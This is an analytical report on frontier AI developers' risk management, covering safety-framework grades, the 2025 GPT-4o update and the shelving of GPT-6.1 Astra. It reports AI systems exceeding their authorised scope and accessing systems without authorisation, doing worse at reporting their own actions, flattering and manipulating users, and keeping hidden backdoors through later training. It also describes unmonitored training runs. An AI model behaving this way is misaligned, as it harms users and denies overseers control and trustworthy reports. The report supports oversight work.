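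The sleeper agents kept their planted behaviour through much more training than this. A likely reason is that their safety training did not include the trigger, so it rarely elicited the behaviour it was supposed to remove. The 164 examples, by contrast, directly contradicted the planted motive. If this explanation is right, early training gives a model little protection against later data that conflicts with it, and a hidden backdoor can survive because nothing in the later data contradicts it.

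Developers' results conflict on whether the effects of midtraining last. Baines and colleagues cite work at OpenAI in which these effects tended to disappear when the model learned to reason, and work at Anthropic in which they could persist through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues expect leading developers to have better methods than the public ones they used, and they ran most of their settings only once. Even so, a developer that relies on early training to shape a model's motives has good reason to search its post-training data for examples that teach the opposite.

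## Do developers follow these practices, and do early warnings change their decisions?

Most leading AI developers have published plans for managing severe risks, but the plans leave out many practices that are normal in other dangerous industries. It is harder to tell whether companies act on warnings, because outsiders mostly hear about warnings that were followed by a cancelled release or a public failure. For example, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that had made some of its testers uneasy, and the update failed publicly. In September 2026, the company held back a model that had done badly in tests.

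### How the published plans score

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will identify, assess and reduce severe risks. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, and that most risk management is still voluntary.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, graded 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Six other companies had made the same promise but not kept it.

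The graders used 65 criteria in four groups. For each criterion, a company received one of seven marks, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than optional ones ("we may"). The four groups counted equally, so Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% averaged 34%, the highest overall score.

| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 | Best commitments combined |
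|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows the score a company would get if it copied the best commitment made by any of the 12 on each criterion. That company would score three times the median. The gap is widest for governance, where companies could adopt roles such as risk officers and auditors from banking or aviation. For risk analysis, even that company would score only 39%, perhaps because good methods don't exist yet.

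Companies did particularly badly on finding risks they had not already listed. None scored above 10% for using open-ended red-teaming to look for unknown kinds of risk. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on having an internal process to identify new kinds of risk after release, and ten scored 10% or less on incorporating such risks into their risk models. An early version of OpenAI's framework set up a dedicated team to look for unknown risks, but the version SaferAI graded did not.

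### Documents and conduct

These grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with strict internal rules scores badly if its document is vague, and a company with detailed promises scores well even if it breaks them. For example, xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold that was far too high.

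SaferAI is not fully neutral. Its criteria come from a risk management framework whose lead author was also one of the graders, and it helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. It disclosed its work for G42 and published its reasons for all 780 marks, so others can check them. Rankings also depend on what the grader assesses. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A company's rank is therefore weak evidence of how safe it is, and the gaps that all 12 companies share are more informative.

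Some of the grades are already out of date. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework that explains how its practices fit the new Californian and European rules. Legal requirements should make these documents more complete, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks.

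Ordinary businesses that build on these models rarely publish anything comparable for outsiders to grade, and Verreydt and colleagues noted that few researchers have studied even their threat modelling. The scores of 12 developers are therefore weak evidence about whether a typical bank or online shop looks for risks before it launches an AI agent.

### Promises that became weaker

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both lost marks. Google DeepMind had written that red-teaming and new threat models "will" lead it to update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough. It changed this to say that it "may" update the safety case if it thinks this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and stopped giving a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of what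 would cross one threshold.

xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Its draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, these changes came without a clear justification. Anthropic did explain at length why its 2026 policy no longer promises to pause development unilaterally, so outsiders can judge that change.

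Several companies also measure their models' risk against that of competitors' models. Google DeepMind's revised framework allows it to justify a release by arguing that the model adds only marginally to the risk from rival models. If five developers took turns releasing a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, each increase might look marginal, but the fifth model would be 61% riskier than the riskiest model at the start. However, a developer that keeps a fixed standard may lose customers to one that doesn't.

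### April 2025: the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for the kinds of replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

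The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns.

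The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Monitoring after release caught the problem fairly quickly, but the update had already reached ChatGPT's users.

OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good.

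### September 2026: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, attributed the decision to the model doing worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within its authorised scope, and the other tested whether it reported what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond its instructions without asking for further directions.

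The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today. Persistence is useful to customers, so OpenAI's decision meant giving up something of commercial value. Outside researchers were testing GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, which suggests that the decision set OpenAI back by only weeks.

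| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Some testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off | Worse than its predecessor on two alignment evaluations |
| Case for release | Good test results and a positive user trial | More persistent in completing tasks |
| Role of behaviour tests | Mostly tracked progress; the tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users | An alignment evaluation could block even internal use |
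| Outcome | Released, then withdrawn within days | Held back before release |

The warning about GPT-6.1 Astra was far more specific, and OpenAI had given such warnings more authority. By September 2026, it required Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff could use them. The public record does not show whether this evaluation stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. A comparison with the model's predecessor also does not show what the pass mark was or whether OpenAI set it before seeing the results.

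Circumstances had changed as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. In the week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Releasing a model that was worse at respecting limits would have been very hard to defend then, whatever the release process required. Because the two decisions differed in so many ways, we cannot tell from comparing them which difference mattered most.

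The GPT-6.1 Astra case also doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep its promise to act on qualitative warnings, because this warning came from measurements. It is harder to act on a weak warning about a product that people like. Anthropic had such a warning about Claude Mythos 5, and it released the more usable of two versions despite that version's slightly worse alignment scores. OpenAI likewise went ahead with GPT-4o despite a warning.

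### Who can say no?

A warning has no effect unless it reaches someone who can stop the work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, one team at OpenAI had noticed its agents' unusual behaviour, but the people who later restarted the tests did not know what the behaviour meant.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. SaferAI scored both the advisory group and the board committee at 90%, although management can also decide without the group. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. No other company described a comparable risk officer in detail.

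Companies across the industry have explained how they decide to approve or stop a model much better than they have explained who can challenge those decisions. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for these procedures, but eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer and seven scored zero for internal audit.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. This objection is serious because the company that bears the commercial cost of a delay also judges whether the delay is necessary. A public regulator would not have that conflict of interest, but it would need to see the test results and understand them within weeks.

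### Thresholds that led to action

Some warnings have changed decisions because the developer acted without waiting for proof of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If the companies had required proof that the models would help, the same results would have justified adding no safeguards.

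A threshold can also stop work before release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, even for a model it never plans to release. The threshold gave OpenAI a reason to act on preliminary evidence, though the company might have paused after the break-in anyway.

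At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). New rules made sense because the incident had exposed gaps. But a threshold does not bind a company that can change it whenever a model gets close. If OpenAI published the old and new wording together and explained the changes, outsiders could at least see whether it had lowered the standard.

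On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR thought the company's models might already have crossed that threshold by the summer. Anthropic said its conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold applies if the acceleration is either observed or expected.

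That wording lets Anthropic warn people before anyone settles the dispute over measurement. Outside pressure may have contributed, since the statement came five days after METR published an estimate of about a doubling. The law may also have contributed, because investors can sue over important omissions from such a filing. Admitting that a threshold has been met is a necessary step, but it is not evidence that the company trained or released any model differently as a result.

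### Assessors inside the company

An outside assessor needs access to the evidence to challenge a developer's judgement. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

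OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These terms improve on the published frameworks, in which none of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Access has also produced results. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the work began, a gap nobody could have found by testing the finished product. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as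 GPT-6 Astra.

These assessors have less power than bank examiners, who work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. The assessors are there by agreement with the company and can only report what they find, and redactions limit even that. Anthropic had a legitimate reason to redact METR's October assessment heavily, since the evidence could help other developers speed up, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

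### Protection for staff who object

Employees often know about a problem before any assessor does. SaferAI gave Anthropic and G42 its highest scores for protecting those who speak up, at 90% each. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI mentioned a whistleblowing policy but scored 25% because it did not promise protection from retaliation in its framework.

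OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One said they were told the problem was how they had communicated with METR.

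An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right, but the statements do suggest that a company that invites assessors in should specify in writing, beforehand, what staff may tell them. Assessors rely on staff to tell them where to look, and without written rules, cautious employees will say very little. The three researchers said they feared that messages about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement.

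Protecting people who raise concerns does not ensure that developers act on them. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that the testers were afraid to speak. They told the company they were uneasy, and the company decided that the user trial mattered more.

### Are the checks worth their cost?

Critics worry that early checks will turn into paperwork. Anthropic's 2025 policy partly supports this concern because it limited outside compliance reviews to procedure. A reviewer could confirm that the company had written a risk report without checking whether the report was correct. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* now argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. How useful this is will depend on whether unsatisfactory documentation can stop the run. But even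 imperfect documentation gives outsiders specific claims to dispute. For example, METR could challenge Anthropic's August estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research because the company had written down both the estimate and the threshold.

Checks also delay useful products, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Suppose a new model would be worth $10 million a week to its users and checking it takes two weeks, a cost of $20 million. If 5% of such models have a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm, and the check catches half of them, it prevents $25 million of expected harm and is only just worthwhile. If the developer does most of the checking during training and delays the release by only three days, the cost falls to about $4 million and the case for checking is much stronger.

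Delaying a release can make users less safe if the new model behaves better than the old one. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra kept to its permitted targets far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so holding it back would have kept people on the worse model for longer. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to replace, so this argument did not apply to it. Developers should therefore compare a new model with the one already in use as well as with a fixed standard.

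Fixed costs favour large firms. An assessment that costs $2 million takes 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $10 million one. For now, the EU's computing threshold exempts most small developers from its strictest rules for general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* offers some further reassurance, because the best commitment on 16 of its 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers. G42, for instance, promised annual external audits. But making a promise is easier than keeping it, and a company with less capable models may never have to act on the most demanding commitments.

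When checks are voluntary, careful developers are at a competitive disadvantage because they pay for checks that careless rivals skip. A rule that binds every developer of comparable models would remove that disadvantage, which is one of the reasons companies give for lowering their standards.
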